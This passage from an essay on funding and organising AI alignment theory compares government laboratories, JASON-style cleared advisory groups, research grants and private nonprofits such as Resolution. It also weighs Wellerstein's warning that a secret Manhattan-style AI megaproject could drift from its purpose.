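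A government-owned laboratory has an advantage if theorists need to watch models during training, because the computers are on site. A separate research center is quicker to start and easier to protect from daily requests. A program could use both by setting up a small center of theorists under its own agreement and giving them offices inside the laboratory. The sponsor could then end one contract without ending the other.

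### JASON

The government can also use theorists who would never move to a secure site. JASON, a group of a few dozen academics, originally mostly physicists, has advised the US government since 1960. Most members have security clearances. The group meets for about six weeks every summer to study questions for defense and other agencies, and its members then return to their universities. Freeman Dyson, who had worked at the IAS since the early 1950s, was a member for many years.

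The arrangement gives theorists access without making them part of the program's permanent staff, much as Los Alamos did with Bohr and Taylor. The program cannot ask members for more calculations after their six weeks end. But forty members would contribute only 240 weeks a year, the same as five full-time theorists who work 48 weeks each. Six weeks is enough to find a flaw in a safety case but probably not to develop a new theory, unless members continue the work at their universities, where they cannot discuss the secret parts.

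Secrecy can keep a theory group's results from other scientists, as it did with JASON's best-known invention. In 1982 the physicist William Happer proposed using a laser to make sodium atoms glow about 90 kilometers above the ground. A telescope could use this artificial star to measure how the air was blurring its view and correct for it. Two French astronomers independently published the idea in 1985, but the military kept its work classified until 1991. Until then, other astronomers knew the principle but not the military's results.

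JASON's members choose their own successors, and this has caused trouble with sponsors. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted the group to accept three new members. JASON refused and DARPA ended its support, although another Pentagon office soon took over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew JASON's contract, and the agency that manages the nuclear weapons program paid for that year's work instead.

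DARPA and JASON each had a case in their 2002 dispute over who should choose JASON's members. A sponsor may reasonably think that professors who elect their friends will miss new fields, and an alignment group chosen by today's leading theorists could easily share their blind spots. But a sponsor who picks the members can choose people who will give the advice it wants. JASON survived the dispute because several agencies wanted its work, so an alignment version should have at least two sponsors from the start.

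The main forms differ in who employs the theorists and how easily a government can drop them.

| Form | Example | Theorists' employer | How the government can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Los Alamos | The contractor | Cut the budget or change the contractor; closing the site is difficult |
| Federally funded research and development center | RAND's work for the Air Force | The organization that runs the center | Decline to renew after at most five years |
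| Part-time cleared group | JASON | Mostly universities | Stop paying for the summer studies |
| Research grants | The UK's Alignment Project | Their existing institutions | Hold no further rounds |

### Wellerstein's objection

Any of these arrangements could exist without a megaproject, and Wellerstein gives reasons to be wary of building one on the wartime model. He argues that secrecy affected everything in the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw government science, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be ruinous. Fewer than a dozen people were supposed to consider how the bomb should be used.

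The project began as protection against a German bomb, but by its end those in charge mostly took for granted that they would use the weapon against Japan. Scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about this, but nobody in power took their proposals seriously. The United States finished the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy.

An alignment megaproject's purpose could change in the same way. Under Hammond's plan, the government would own the most powerful models in the world to study them, and a later president might decide to use them for other purposes too. Theorists who had joined to make AI safe would then be in the same position as the Chicago scientists.

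Supporters can reply that Wellerstein allows for a repeat when the threat is comparable to a Nazi bomb, and that a new project doesn't have to copy the secrecy. Aschenbrenner himself thought Congress should be involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. Hastings-Woodhouse would set limits in advance, beyond which development must stop, and give a board legal authority to enforce them.

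This answers the complaint about Congress better than the one about purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse herself points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. A government that believed it was racing China would have the same excuse, and Congress could change the board's powers. Wellerstein's objection is therefore strong against a project that builds advanced AI while aligning it, but much weaker against a program that only funds alignment research, because such a program would have no weapon to misuse and far less to hide.

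Wellerstein mentions the Human Genome Project as a possibly better, though imperfect, model. Its American funders set aside between 3 and 5 percent of their budgets to study its ethical, legal and social effects. Congress could reserve a share for alignment theory in the same way, and a share of 0.4 percent would hardly affect the rest of the budget. This would guarantee the theorists funding, but the rest of the program could still ignore their findings.

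### Paying for theorists outside the state

Some alignment theorists have already chosen to work outside government, at Resolution. Its first researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of statistical theory to neural networks. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its $160 million grant would fund the illustrative budget's 40 theorists for four years.

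Speed is one reason to prefer private money. Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant six weeks after their first conversation. The British Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and announced its awards the following February. The comparison is a little unfair, since judging one well-known group takes less time than judging 800 applicants, but a government would struggle to give so much to one group without a competition. Resolution also needs no clearances for its staff and can pay well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities. If private donors will pay for alignment theory on these terms, a megaproject may only draw the same people into a slower organization.

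Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of Resolution, was formerly the British institute's chief scientist. His departure is weak evidence that government is a bad place for theorists. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls the institute his favorite job so far and gives family reasons for leaving. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of an interview, he thinks alignment researchers in AI companies should consider moving to government or to independent nonprofits. He argues that government posts offer knowledge of national security, direct access to policymakers, and credibility with other countries.

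Private funding also recreates a weakness of RAND, whose theorists depended on their patron. Resolution starts with one funder but hopes to find others, and it expects new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Theorists who depend on fortunes made in AI may find it awkward to conclude that a particular company should stop. They would at least have more than one possible patron, unlike RAND's mathematicians in 1950.

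The larger difficulty is access to companies' training runs. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. If its theorists need to know what happened while a company trained its most advanced model, they have to ask, and the company can refuse. A donor can't change that, but a legislature could require developers to keep records of their largest training runs and open them to approved outside theorists under a duty of confidence. This would need inspectors and lawyers more than a secret site or $10 billion a year, and the theorists would still work for employers who could not assign them urgent calculations from the next training run.
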